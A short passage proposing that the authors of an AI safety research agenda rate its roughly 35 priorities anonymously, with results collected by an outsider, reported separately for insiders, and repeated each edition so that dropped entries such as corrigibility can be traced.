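Researchers may also favour their own work, so the agenda could report ratings separately for people who work on a direction and people who don't. With only ten authors, colleagues might guess who gave which rating, so someone outside the group should collect the answers and publish only the totals. Guessing would be harder in a group of 100.

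Rating the 35 or so priorities in the 2026 Singapore note on both questions would take each participant less than 25 minutes, assuming about 70 answers at 20 seconds each, and the participants were together for two days. The organisers could repeat the exercise for each edition. If an entry like the one on corrigibility then disappeared, readers could check whether its ratings had fallen beforehand.
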